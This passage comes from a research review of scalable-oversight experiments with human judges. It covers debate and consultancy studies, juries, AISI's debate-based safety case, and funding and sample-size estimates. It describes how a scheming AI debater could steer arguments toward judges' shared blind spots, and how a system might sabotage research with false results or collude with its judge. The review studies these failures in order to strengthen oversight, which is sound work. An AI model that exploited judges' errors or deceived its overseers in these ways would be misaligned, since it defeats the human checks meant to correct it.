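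They also wrote that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight procedure than with open consultancy from a frontier model. The debate studies with favourable results had mostly compared debate with ordinary consultancy, which is easier to beat. The fact-checking study at Google DeepMind is nearly an exception, but its researchers chose sentences on which the AI was unsure.

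A procedure could therefore be useful against a deceptive adviser and still add nothing to a mostly honest one. The Modulo study tested a different kind of help from the debate experiments, against a harder baseline, so it is not a failed repetition of them. It shows most clearly that giving people more time, search engines and a list of things to check is not enough.

### Marked mistakes and free-form debate

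A two-option question is a crude test of oversight, since a judge who understands nothing will still be right half the time. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected worked solutions with the mistakes marked. An experimenter could give participants a flawed solution, let them use a critic or read a debate, and check whether they found the mistake, which is much harder to do by luck. This would also help show why participants rejected a wrong answer, which the researchers in the first Modulo experiment had to find out by reading conversations.

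Experts confirmed the mistakes. Models had made some of them without being told to, including all those in one set of medical questions. These uninstructed mistakes are probably more realistic than ones a researcher has planted. But an AI system acting to avoid detection might hide its mistakes better, and the researchers suggest adding examples from models trained to do this.

Marking exactly where an argument goes wrong is also difficult. On some of the science and mathematics problems, the location was ambiguous even to people who knew both the right answer and the flawed one. A human study would need a rule for participants who point to a step just before or after the marked mistake, since they might still have understood what was wrong. The published tests of models used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide whether a reported mistake matched the experts' description, and the researchers list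 this as a possible source of bias.

The collection was already becoming too easy for strong models when it appeared. Frontier models of the time matched or beat a conservative estimate of human expert performance on most of its parts. It is still useful for studies with people, because the judges in a sandwiching experiment are supposed to know less than the model, but it limits what researchers can learn about mistakes that experts would miss.

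Recchia also co-wrote *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* about debates in ordinary language. The journal's listing doesn't identify the judges, so the paper can't count here as a human-judged study.

### Can people and AI divide the work of spotting harm?

Rishub Jain has been studying how to combine human and AI judgements, first in the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind and then in a project under SPAR, the mentoring programme for AI safety research. The task in the SPAR project was to identify harm in conversations with AI systems, in areas such as health and the control of computers. The project continued into spring 2026 with a team of about 25 advisers and mentees.

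In autumn 2025, the team developed ways to estimate how confident a verdict is, to combine human and AI verdicts, and to divide a task between humans and AI. For the spring, it planned to improve these methods and test new ways for AI to assist human raters. Participants came from Prolific. Jain's funding proposal, which describes these plans, doesn't include the number of participants or any accuracy results.

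The plan was to use tasks on which both people and AI systems are right less than 70% of the time. These tasks leave much more room for improvement than the fact-checking study, where the AI alone was already fairly accurate. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. Both will be wrong in only 9% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 91% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, combining their answers gains nothing. The gain depends on how much their mistakes differ and how well the confidence estimates show whom to believe.

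However, choosing tasks on which people and AI both score badly may select tasks with wrong answer keys as well as hard ones. Wrong keys are more likely here than in a set of exam questions because harm is often a matter of opinion. The team planned to take some tasks from existing research and create others, for example by tampering with material. Experimenters who alter material themselves can know exactly what is wrong with it, but the alteration may be easier to spot than a harm that arises naturally.

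The spring project also included building a platform for collecting human ratings, which other researchers could use for free. Jain thought this was worth the effort because the platforms academics use have many faults. If the new platform works, it may help the field more than any single accuracy result, since small teams now spend much of their time setting up such experiments. Like the fact-checking study, though, the project doesn't test an assistant that tries to mislead the raters.

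### Independent debate research with model judges

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, hosts Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* on its website. Michael discusses experiments by NYU and other groups, so the talk isn't evidence that FAR.AI has run its own human-judged study.

Palaestra Research, another independent group, studies debate but uses language models as judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates about code, logic and mathematics. In a June 2026 update, they report that debate improved on consultancy only when the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was capable enough to benefit when judging arguments by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

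This resembles the threshold that Irving and Askell guessed at in 2019, but it doesn't show whether people are above or below it. A model's ability to judge code or mathematics is a poor guide to how well an untrained person would judge them. Newer models may argue for wrong answers well enough that NYU's abandoned code debates are worth repeating with human judges.

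## What are government institutes doing?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants outside researchers to answer several questions, including whether people judge well enough for debate to help them. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, AISI is the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. Geoffrey Irving, who called for human experiments in 2019 while at OpenAI, now works at AISI. Its alignment team has focused first on training AI systems to be honest, and debate is the method it has developed in most detail.

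### Why AISI's argument for safety depends on human judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Its developer has used debate to train it to be honest.

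The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. The system has learned to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers almost every time.
3. It stays that accurate in use, because training continues.
4. The few mistakes that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Human judges matter most to the second claim. To support it, Buhl and colleagues start from a procedure that would be impossible to run in practice: mapping every argument and counterargument about a question as a branching tree and asking a judge about every branch. They assume that this would nearly always produce the right answer. A real debate follows only one branch, but skilled debaters choose their moves by anticipating the others, so the winner should usually be the side that would have won across the whole tree. They compare this to a game of Go, which covers a tiny share of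 the possible moves but is still evidence of which player is stronger.

Debate is therefore a quicker way to get the verdict that judges would reach if they considered everything. If people misjudge the individual branches, the full tree gives a wrong answer, and a debate that works perfectly gives the same wrong answer with less effort.

Buhl and colleagues call the requirement "good human input", meaning that human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge in debates. In their sketch, a model imitates the human judges during training, so people's systematic errors must be limited and the model must not differ systematically from the judges. The second condition could fail if the model schemes, perhaps with the system it is judging.

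Random errors by the judge do little harm. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 10% of debates, the honest debater still wins nine times out of ten, and training will favour honesty. But if the judge goes wrong whenever a debater makes a certain kind of statistical claim, a dishonest debater who makes that claim will win every time, and training will favour the claim. More thorough training would then make matters worse, because the system would have more chances to discover what works on the judge.

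The fourth claim would be weaker too. Buhl and colleagues already assume the worst about the remaining mistakes, since a scheming system might make them exactly where judges can't catch them. They argue that the isolated data centre can tolerate a small number of these, but the number may not be small if judges have more blind spots than the developer believes.

A developer could look for blind spots by running trial debates and comparing the verdicts with known answers in subjects that have them, such as mathematics. Buhl and colleagues see several weaknesses in this evidence. Results from mathematics may not carry over to questions that nobody can check, researchers can look only for biases they know about, and it is unclear how much systematic error is too much. The sketch covers only technical questions, partly because people should be less prone to moral and emotional bias there. Buhl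 and colleagues still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to achieve, and they don't think anyone could make a strong safety case from the sketch today.

### How a debater can steer towards a judge's mistakes

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) restates the requirement as an assumption that researchers could in principle test. Let *H*(*x*) be people's answer to question *x*, and let *μ* describe how often each question comes up. The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, although nobody knows which ones:

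Pr(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ *ε*, for *x* drawn from *μ*

It is hard to decide which questions to count. Debaters choose the claims they make, so the questions that reach the judge may be very different from the ones people normally answer. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but a dishonest debater arranges the argument so that 40% of the judge's questions come from that 1%. The judge will be wrong at least 40% of the time, even though the 1% figure was accurate.

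Irving points out that researchers can observe trained debaters to find out which questions they put to judges. A safety case depends on how accurately people answer those questions, but a study that draws its questions from an exam or a set of stories measures their accuracy on questions the experimenter chose.

Irving also proposes a rule to limit the damage from judges' wrong answers. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, up to a share *ε* of the total. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on a small set of answers that people may have got wrong. Bob's full list of questions would be too long to write out, so Irving suggests asking a saved copy of Bob, as each question comes up, whether it is on the list. Saved copies also make cross-examination possible.

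A reader objected that the answers relevant to one debate may cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every one of them and Alice would lose even when she was right. The proof that the rule works assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving says it is less clear what happens with realistic ones.

Another reader asked how to measure *ε* for questions without known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judges with expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise *ε* until the method stops being useful, then lower it a little. The second approach would set the safety margin by how much error the method can tolerate and still be useful, so it wouldn't show that people's errors fall within that margin.

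Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied the same problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and urgently call for solutions. In a recursive debate, the debaters repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones, and the judge rules only on the last. This gives a dishonest debater many chances to reach a claim the judge will get wrong. For example, if judges reliably misjudge 5% of small claims, and the debater can choose among 20 unrelated ways to break up the argument, there is a 64% chance that at least one leads to such a claim (1 − 0.95²⁰).

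Rhetorical tricks swayed Liu and colleagues' judges in the detective-story debates, which is some evidence that people have weaknesses of this kind. But nobody has yet trained a debater against human judges to see how many it would find.

### When does a jury help?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce judge hacking, especially if the jurors differ. A majority vote cancels out mistakes that jurors make separately, but not ones they share.

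Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A jury of three is right if all three jurors are right (34.3%) or exactly two are (44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. Seven jurors would be right 87.4% of the time, and a large enough jury would almost never be wrong.

Now suppose the jurors share a blind spot, so that each has a 10% chance of being right on a quarter of the questions and a 90% chance on the rest. Each juror is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three is right only 73.6% of the time, and a vote of seven only 74.9%. No jury of any size can do better than 75%, because adding jurors also makes the verdict more likely to be wrong on the questions in the blind spot.

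Finally, suppose three jurors each have a blind spot of the same size, but the blind spots don't overlap, so at least two jurors can see any question clearly. The last column of the table gives the jury's accuracy if a dishonest debater steers every debate to the questions on which the jury does worst.

| Jurors' mistakes | One juror | Three jurors | Three jurors, worst questions |
|---|---|---|---|
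| Independent | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Same blind spot | 70% | 74% | 3% |
| Different blind spots | 70% | 86% | 83% |

When jurors share a blind spot, the jury does worse on those questions than a single juror would, because a single juror is right 10% of the time. Testing this jury on ordinary questions would show a small improvement but not reveal the danger. If the jurors have different blind spots, the debater gains little by steering.

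Earlier experiments give some idea of how much people's mistakes overlap. In Khan and colleagues' debates, pooling verdicts removed more than half of the errors, so judges must often have made mistakes on different questions. In Anthropic's sandwiching study, by contrast, the combined vote on exam questions was sometimes wrong even at the highest possible confidence. The participants had all consulted the same assistant, which could have misled them in the same way.

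Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave four questions about juries open: how to use jurors' confidence, how much diversity matters, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to mix people with AI systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* offers first results on all four, but the gains from pooling people's votes were small or uncertain. It more clearly supports the warning about shared errors. When copies of one model shared a false belief, majority voting kept the error and larger panels didn't help.

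### "AI alignment is a human problem"

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (May 2026), makes a broader case for studying the people who supervise AI. Social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe for people to delegate work to each other. AI systems lack those restraints, fail in ways people don't expect, and act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to follow easily. Developers therefore rely on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data and collecting preferences to auditing systems and watching them work, but researchers have hardly examined the psychology of these judgements.

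Voudouris and colleagues conclude that alignment research should aim to strengthen human supervision, and they identify five bottlenecks:

- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement**, as when a needlessly long argument wins votes.
- **Plural and contested values**, where people disagree about what a good answer is.
- **Limited attention and throughput**, since people can check only a small part of what AI systems produce.
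- **Limited counterfactual reasoning**, or difficulty in working out what would have happened if something had been different.
- **Expertise-limited verification**, where the judge doesn't know enough to check the work.

Human-judged oversight experiments have mostly dealt with bias and lack of expertise. They can't be used to learn much about contested values, because they need questions with known answers. The judges also read only a handful of short debates, which isn't enough work to strain their attention.

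It is easier to defend the claim that alignment has a neglected human part than the claim that it is largely a human problem. AISI's own safety case also depends on assurance that a system didn't hold back winning strategies during training and that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, and even perfect judges wouldn't guarantee either. But solving both problems would be little use if the judges rewarded wrong answers, and far fewer experiments have tested people than models.

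### Which experiments does AISI want others to run?

AISI funds outside research through the Alignment Project. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, AISI asks researchers to test oversight procedures on people, and to have people play the AI's role where models can't yet follow a procedure. This revives the method Irving and Askell proposed in 2019. AISI also wants small trials of the experimental designs.

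One request is for human experiments that test whether cross-examination helps, as OpenAI's researchers hoped it would. Cross-examination would fill a gap in AISI's preferred procedure. A judge who sees only one part of an argument can't notice a shift in meaning like the one with "the iceberg". Buhl and colleagues say cross-examination avoids this problem, which prover-estimator debate still has, and they hope someone will combine the two.

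AISI also asks for the first test of prover-estimator debate with people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) sets out the theory. One debater, the prover, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The estimator can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. If the argument rests on ten unrelated claims that each have an even chance of being true, the estimator can put each at 50%. The chance that all ten are true is then about 0.1%, so the argument fails even though neither debater knows which claims are false.

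People may find the estimator's role hard because it requires accurate probabilities, and participants in several earlier experiments were overconfident. A disappointing result could therefore mean that the procedure doesn't work or only that people are poor estimators, so the experimenters would need to measure participants' calibration separately.

AISI's third request concerns stability, which means that small changes in the inputs don't change the outcome. Long arguments can easily be unstable. A judge who is 99% sure of each step in the earlier 30-step argument should be about 74% sure of the conclusion, but a judge who is 97% sure of each step should be only about 40% sure, which flips the verdict. Rewording a question could probably shift someone's estimate by those two points. Prover-estimator debate gives no answer to an unstable question, which is safe but not useful, so AISI wants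 to know how much small changes matter in practice. It knew of no earlier work on this with human participants.

Other questions in the agenda concern the people who rate AI outputs, with or without a debate. Some already have partial answers.

| What AISI wants to know | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|
| Does weighting verdicts by confidence help? | It did in Khan and colleagues' debates, but confidence was no guide in the detective stories |
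| Does discussion before a verdict help? | It barely changed accuracy in the science debates |
| Does more time help? | Twenty minutes of research left Recchia and colleagues' participants no better than GPT-4 alone |
| Does questioning the strong model help? | It exposed about a fifth of GPT-3.5's mistakes |
| Do people rely too much on AI assistants? | Google DeepMind's raters did when they saw the AI's verdict |

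Raters who think longer produce fewer ratings, and these experiments didn't address whether their verdicts improve enough to make up for the smaller amount of training data. AISI also asks whether people can learn which cases deserve more thought. It asks, too, whether anything about a model's answers or internal workings could show non-experts when to trust it, as tone and confidence sometimes do with human experts.

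The agenda also covers human auditors, who would check suspicious actions by AI systems that might be scheming. Auditors may not know the code they are reviewing, may not be allowed to see sensitive material, and may lose concentration because nearly everything they see is harmless. The last problem is hard to study. If one action in a thousand is harmful, 100 participants who each review 200 actions will see only about 20 harmful ones in total. Experimenters can add more harmful actions, but that removes the monotony they want to study.

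In its general research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team asks for tests of how best to collect human verdicts during training, and invites people who could run experiments with human participants to get in touch. It also cautions that good results from sandwiching could hide failures on other tasks, because oversight methods may work unusually well on tasks where people can easily check an AI.

### The 2026 workshop

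AISI has also tried to recruit cognitive scientists to this research. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, proposed a half-day workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 annual meeting and described it as "a call to arms". Two of the five organisers, Voudouris and Christopher Summerfield, work at AISI. The others are at Harvard, Edinburgh and New York University.

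The workshop had four questions: what AI systems should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how using AI changes people's values, and what human feedback measures. The second is the problem of scalable oversight, and the organisers linked three of the six planned talks to it. The talk titles suggest broader subjects, however, such as "Alignment as collective action", and none refers to an experiment with human judges. The most direct opportunity to plan one was a 30-minute session for small groups to discuss which experiments would most advance the field. The organisers also set aside time at the end to explain how participants could get funding from AISI or work with it.

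### What has AISI itself published?

The requests and the workshop are evidence of what AISI wants to learn, but they should not count as oversight experiments. The alignment team's series of posts on debate, which Hilton (2025) introduced in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, consists of a research agenda, the safety-case sketch and four posts on theoretical problems. The *Cognitive Science* agenda cites earlier human experiments by Parrish, Michael, Rahman and their colleagues at universities. AISI's researchers were still publishing on human supervision in 2026, but the papers by Voudouris and his co-authors are arguments and theory.

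AISI's large human study from that year is about persuasion. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study doesn't test oversight, since a decision to donate, for instance, has no correct answer to score it against.

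If AI systems can now out-argue champions, Irving and Askell's worry about weak human debaters applies even to experiments with experienced ones, such as the members of NYU's debate team. Greater persuasiveness might still help judges if it helps the side arguing for the truth more than the other side, as Khan and colleagues found with a model judge. To test this with human judges, researchers would have to have the same systems argue both the true and the false side of questions with known answers and count how often the judges choose correctly.

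## Who pays for these studies, and what do they cost?

Anyone who runs one of AISI's proposed experiments will have to pay for participants, the use of AI models and the researchers' time, though participants can cost surprisingly little.

### The price of one experiment

Liu and colleagues planned to recruit 400 people through Prolific for the detective-story debates at Brown University, with 20 for each plain debate and five for each debate with a rhetorical trick. Each person received $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus $0.50 if they picked the real culprit.

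All 400 places filled, so the basic payments came to $1,800 and the bonuses to at most $200. About half the participants picked the culprit, so the total was probably near $1,900. The researchers then excluded 31 people who had failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369 usable verdicts at a little over $5 each. Prolific adds a fee, but even a fee of one third would bring the total to about $2,500.

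At these prices, the cost of participants doesn't explain why the study couldn't establish which tricks work. The margin of error for each trick was about 11 percentage points. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many participants, or 1,600 people, would roughly halve them. That would be enough to distinguish effects of the estimated size, 7 to 11 points, from zero. Paying those participants would cost at most $8,000. The researchers would also want more stories, since adding judges doesn't test whether a result from four stories holds for others.

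Brown's study cost little because the judges needed no special knowledge, each judged a single debate, and language models did the debating. In Modulo's main experiment, 106 freelancers each spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, or roughly 1,700 hours in total. That would cost about $30,500 at Brown's hourly rate. The last 39 participants could also earn $15 for every right answer. At around 73% accuracy, their bonuses would have averaged about $525 each, or $20,500 in total, which is ten times what Brown's whole sample cost.

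Debates between people cost more per verdict because each one needs two debaters as well as a judge. If a debate lasts an hour, as some of OpenAI's early ones did, and all three people earn $18 an hour, one verdict costs $54. If the debaters are subject experts who charge $100 an hour and the judge still earns $18, it costs $218.

| Design | Time | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's detective debates | 400 people, 15 minutes each | At most $2,000 |
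| The same, four times as large | 1,600 people, 15 minutes each | At most $8,000 |
| Modulo's main experiment, at an assumed $18 an hour | About 1,700 hours | About $30,500, plus $20,500 in bonuses |
| 400 debates between people, at an assumed $18 an hour | 1,200 hours | $21,600 |
| The same, with expert debaters at an assumed $100 an hour | 1,200 hours | $87,200 |

Experts can add to the cost of a study even when they don't debate, because someone has to check the answer key. No subject expert checked the 100 questions in Carro and colleagues' science debates. A check would have removed one of the study's main weaknesses for about $5,000, at half an hour per question and $100 an hour. That is a modest price, though more than Brown paid all its participants combined.

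### Salaries and models

Researchers' time usually costs far more than participants' time. An award from AISI's Alignment Project gives a rough idea of the cost. The German ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced in *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) that the award would pay for five full-time researchers for two years. The fund's grants went up to £1 million, so if this was a single grant, it provided at most £100,000 per researcher per year. At half that rate, three months of one person's work would cost £12,500, several times the payments to Brown's participants.

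Five people wrote the Brown paper. They generated and checked 68 debates, built the online experiment and analysed the written explanations that 242 participants gave. Universities often pay for such work through salaries and student stipends, so the cost doesn't appear in a study's budget. An independent group like Modulo has to raise the money itself.

Language models are attractive as judges when a study needs a very large number of verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models. At $5 each, 75,000 human verdicts would cost $375,000. Training a debater would take many more, so the price of human judges matters much more for training than for a one-off test.

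### Philanthropic grants for human studies

The largest grant that can be tied to human-judged oversight experiments went to Modulo Research, for which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $408,255 over two years. The grant also covered developing datasets and evaluations of what models can do, so only part of it paid for experiments with people. Gabriel Recchia's work on *FindTheFlaws* fits the description of the dataset work.

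Open Philanthropy separately recommended two contracts, together worth $126,250 over two years, with Surge AI, which had supplied the participants for Anthropic's 2022 study. Surge was to help Recchia produce data for sandwiching experiments and capability evaluations. At $18 an hour, the contracts would pay for about 7,000 hours of work, before deducting Surge's share. With the other award, the total comes to $534,505, roughly a quarter of it set aside for data.

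Open Philanthropy says it doesn't normally publish contractor agreements and made an exception here. Other such payments may therefore be missing from public records, and a grant total can understate what a funder spends on human participants. There is no sign of a later grant to Modulo. The two-year funding has probably run out, since the contracts already existed when Open Philanthropy updated the amount in March 2024.

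### Grants for scalable oversight that need not involve people

Grants labelled "scalable oversight" often pay for work other than human-judged experiments. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for empirical and theoretical research on scalable oversight by Samet Oymak, a professor who works on machine learning, as one of three grants for the same work. The description doesn't mention human participants, and "empirical" research in this field can mean experiments on models alone, as in Google DeepMind's studies with model judges.

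Khan's funding shows how hard it is to separate money for human judging from money for computing. ARM Fund's *Akbir Khan* describes a $55,000 grant that the charitable fund made to him in October 2023 for computing in debate research, with the stated aim of making it easier for human overseers to check the output of smarter AI systems. Khan's 2024 paper did use human judges, but this grant wasn't meant to pay them. It would be generous to count the grant as support for human studies, though those studies also need funding for the debaters that people judge.

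Much larger sums go to technical safety research as a whole. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Modulo's grant and the Surge contracts averaged about $267,000 a year, or roughly 2% of that. The comparison is loose because the grants may have started before 2024, but it suggests human oversight experiments were a minor interest even for their largest known backer. Transformer, a news publication about AI, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

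The AI Safety Fund supports work on other problems. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that the fund had awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, which is a form of oversight done by software rather than people.

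### Studies that run on small sums

Rishub Jain's project on combining human and AI judgements cost $18,000 in autumn 2025. SPAR provided $16,000 and Jain paid the rest. For spring 2026, SPAR gave $20,000, of which Jain allotted $16,000 to human experiments, $3,500 to running models and $500 to hosting the new rating platform.

He then asked for another $30,000 to cover the remaining two months of the project and up to three months of finishing work:

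- $15,000 for human experiments
- $6,000 for running larger models and trying more ways of measuring confidence
- $5,000 for training models to give better confidence estimates
- $4,000 for subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for about half of the mentees

It is unclear whether anyone met the request. With full funding, the spring project would have had $50,000, including $31,000 for human experiments. At Brown's rate of $18 an hour, that would pay participants for about 1,700 hours, roughly as many as Modulo's main experiment used.

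Neither the spring budget nor the request includes wages, although the team had 25 advisers and mentees. If each of them worked ten hours a week for 12 weeks, their time would be worth $54,000 even at the rate Brown paid its participants. The project was cheap largely because the people running it didn't need to earn a living from it. A team like this can run a good experiment but may struggle to keep its members for several more.

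Carro and colleagues also relied on small programmes. They thank a Brazilian AI governance centre, the Centro de Estudos em Governança de Inteligência Artificial, for funding their project, and the Kairos Pathfinder Program for further financial support. They don't give the amounts. If they paid each of the roughly 690 people they recruited what Brown paid, the participants cost at most about $3,450. The real figure may be higher because some people stayed for group discussions, each with a coordinator present.

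The published amounts for Modulo, Surge and Jain's project add up to about $572,500, of which Open Philanthropy supplied 93%. This total leaves out university salaries and funders whose contributions are unknown, so it isn't an estimate of the field's whole budget. But independent work has clearly depended on this one donor, and a change in its priorities could affect much of that work.

### Public money and the Alignment Project

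The Alignment Project is by far the largest public source of funding that human-judged studies could draw on. AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the total reached £27 million and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. That averages about £450,000 per project, although individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

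UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them refine their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals. Grants went to fewer than 8% of the original applicants, or more than half of those invited to submit full proposals.

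Human-judged experiments were well within the fund's scope, since the cognitive science call from UK AISI invited work on human judges. How many of the 60 winners are running such experiments is harder to establish. AISI describes the projects as covering mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but it doesn't give a figure for studies with human participants. Descriptions of six awards offer some clues:

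| Award | What the researchers plan to study | Human judges? |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them, with reasoning people can inspect | None mentioned |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | The economics of rules and incentives for AI systems | None mentioned |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A more predictable method of training models | None mentioned |
| Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training produces a misaligned system | None mentioned |
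| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | What data AI agents need in order to reflect honest human preferences | Possible, but not stated |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Whether models can tell when someone is testing them | None mentioned |

AISI chose the first three as examples of the fund's range. The next two come from *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, an announcement by Stanford's department of management science and engineering. The project led by John Duchi is the most likely to collect judgements from people, but it may not compare them with known answers. Six awards out of 60, none picked at random, can't show that the fund has neglected human studies, but they do show that not all of its £27 million is for testing human judges.

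The grant for LawZero's project concerns human oversight but doesn't include a human experiment. The project's system is supposed to make a model's reasoning easier for people to inspect. Testing whether people who inspect that reasoning catch more mistakes would take a study much like the ones at NYU or Modulo.

Researchers may have to wait some time for the next chance to apply. When AISI announced the first awards, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. It has since closed applications and says on the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The first round also gave newcomers to AI safety, such as psychologists, little time to prepare, because applications were open for only six weeks during the summer holidays. They opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September,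 according to UK AISI's *How to apply*.

AISI also launched a Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the fund concentrates on four security challenges but accepts other ideas for making AI safe. The smallest grant would easily cover participants' pay in any of the online experiments described here. But AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Prolific participants expect their money within days, so a small group would need enough cash to pay them before the grant money arrived.

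National science funders are involved mainly through these larger arrangements. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, supports the Alignment Project, as do the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and an Australian government department. Public research bodies may also have paid indirectly for some of the science debates. Several of the paper's authors list an affiliation with CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and one author lists Inria, a French public research institute. But an affiliation doesn't show who paid for the work, and the acknowledgements include no grant from either body. Liu and colleagues don't name a funder in the main text of the Brown paper.

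### What company support means for independence

AI companies now help pay for research done outside the companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back the project. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", and said the contribution complements the company's internal alignment work.

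AISI's selection process gives grantees some protection from the donors' influence. Applicants deal with the institute, and by its account the decisions depend on its own assessment, the reviewers and the board, not on the donors. The donors still have some say in how the programme develops, since AISI says that the coalition of funders may consider larger projects in future. A research team that hopes for another grant may also hesitate to embarrass a company that pays for a fifth of the fund. There is no evidence that this has happened, and AISI's role as an intermediary should make it less likely than if a company paid the team directly.

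Anthropic's support for the science debates was smaller and came through another organisation. Zurich AI Safety, a local group, chose the project as one of the best submissions at Swiss AI Safety Day, and the prize was credit for using Anthropic's models. The researchers then published results unfavourable to the company, such as Claude Sonnet 4's lower accuracy after debates, which is some reassurance that the credits didn't shape the conclusions.

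People affiliated with Anthropic co-wrote both Khan and colleagues' study and NYU's 2023 debate study. Co-authorship can be a closer connection than funding, because it gives people a say in the research that a donor of credits may not have.

Teams that take no money from AI companies still depend on those companies' models. In NYU's code debates, for example, Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for wrong answers, and a larger grant alone would not have changed that.

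In-kind support also makes some experiments cheaper than others. As well as grants, the Alignment Project offered access to computing worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute's Alignment* (2025). Computing and model credits can pay for AI judges and for the AI debaters that human-judged studies need, but they can't pay people. A team with plenty of credits but little cash can add 10,000 verdicts from a model much more easily than 400 from people.

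## What keeps the studies small and artificial?

Participants cost little enough that several of these studies could have been larger. Suppose researchers want to know whether an oversight procedure raises accuracy on two-option questions from 50%, the score for guessing, to 60%. One group of judges uses the procedure, another group doesn't, and each person gives one verdict. For 80% statistical power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many judges:

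*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true accuracy rates. The formula gives 385 judges per group, and a slightly more exact version gives about 390, or 780 in total. If the procedure raises accuracy only to 55%, each group needs about 1,560 judges, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

The table applies the same reasoning to four published comparisons. It treats every verdict as independent, which makes the studies where one person gave several verdicts look stronger than they are.

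| Comparison | Verdicts in each group | Chance of detecting a ten-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| NYU, debate and consultancy | 154 and 96 | 46% |
| UCLA, debate and consultancy | 448 and 448 | 88% |
| Buenos Aires and Genoa, debate and consultancy | 92 and 80 | 26% |
| Modulo's first experiment, with and without arguments | About 384 each | 89% |

Small studies can also exaggerate an effect. With samples the size of NYU's, a difference must be about ten points or more to be statistically significant. If debate's true advantage were five points, any significant result would show at least twice that. UCLA's larger study also found a ten-point lead, which makes NYU's figure somewhat more credible.

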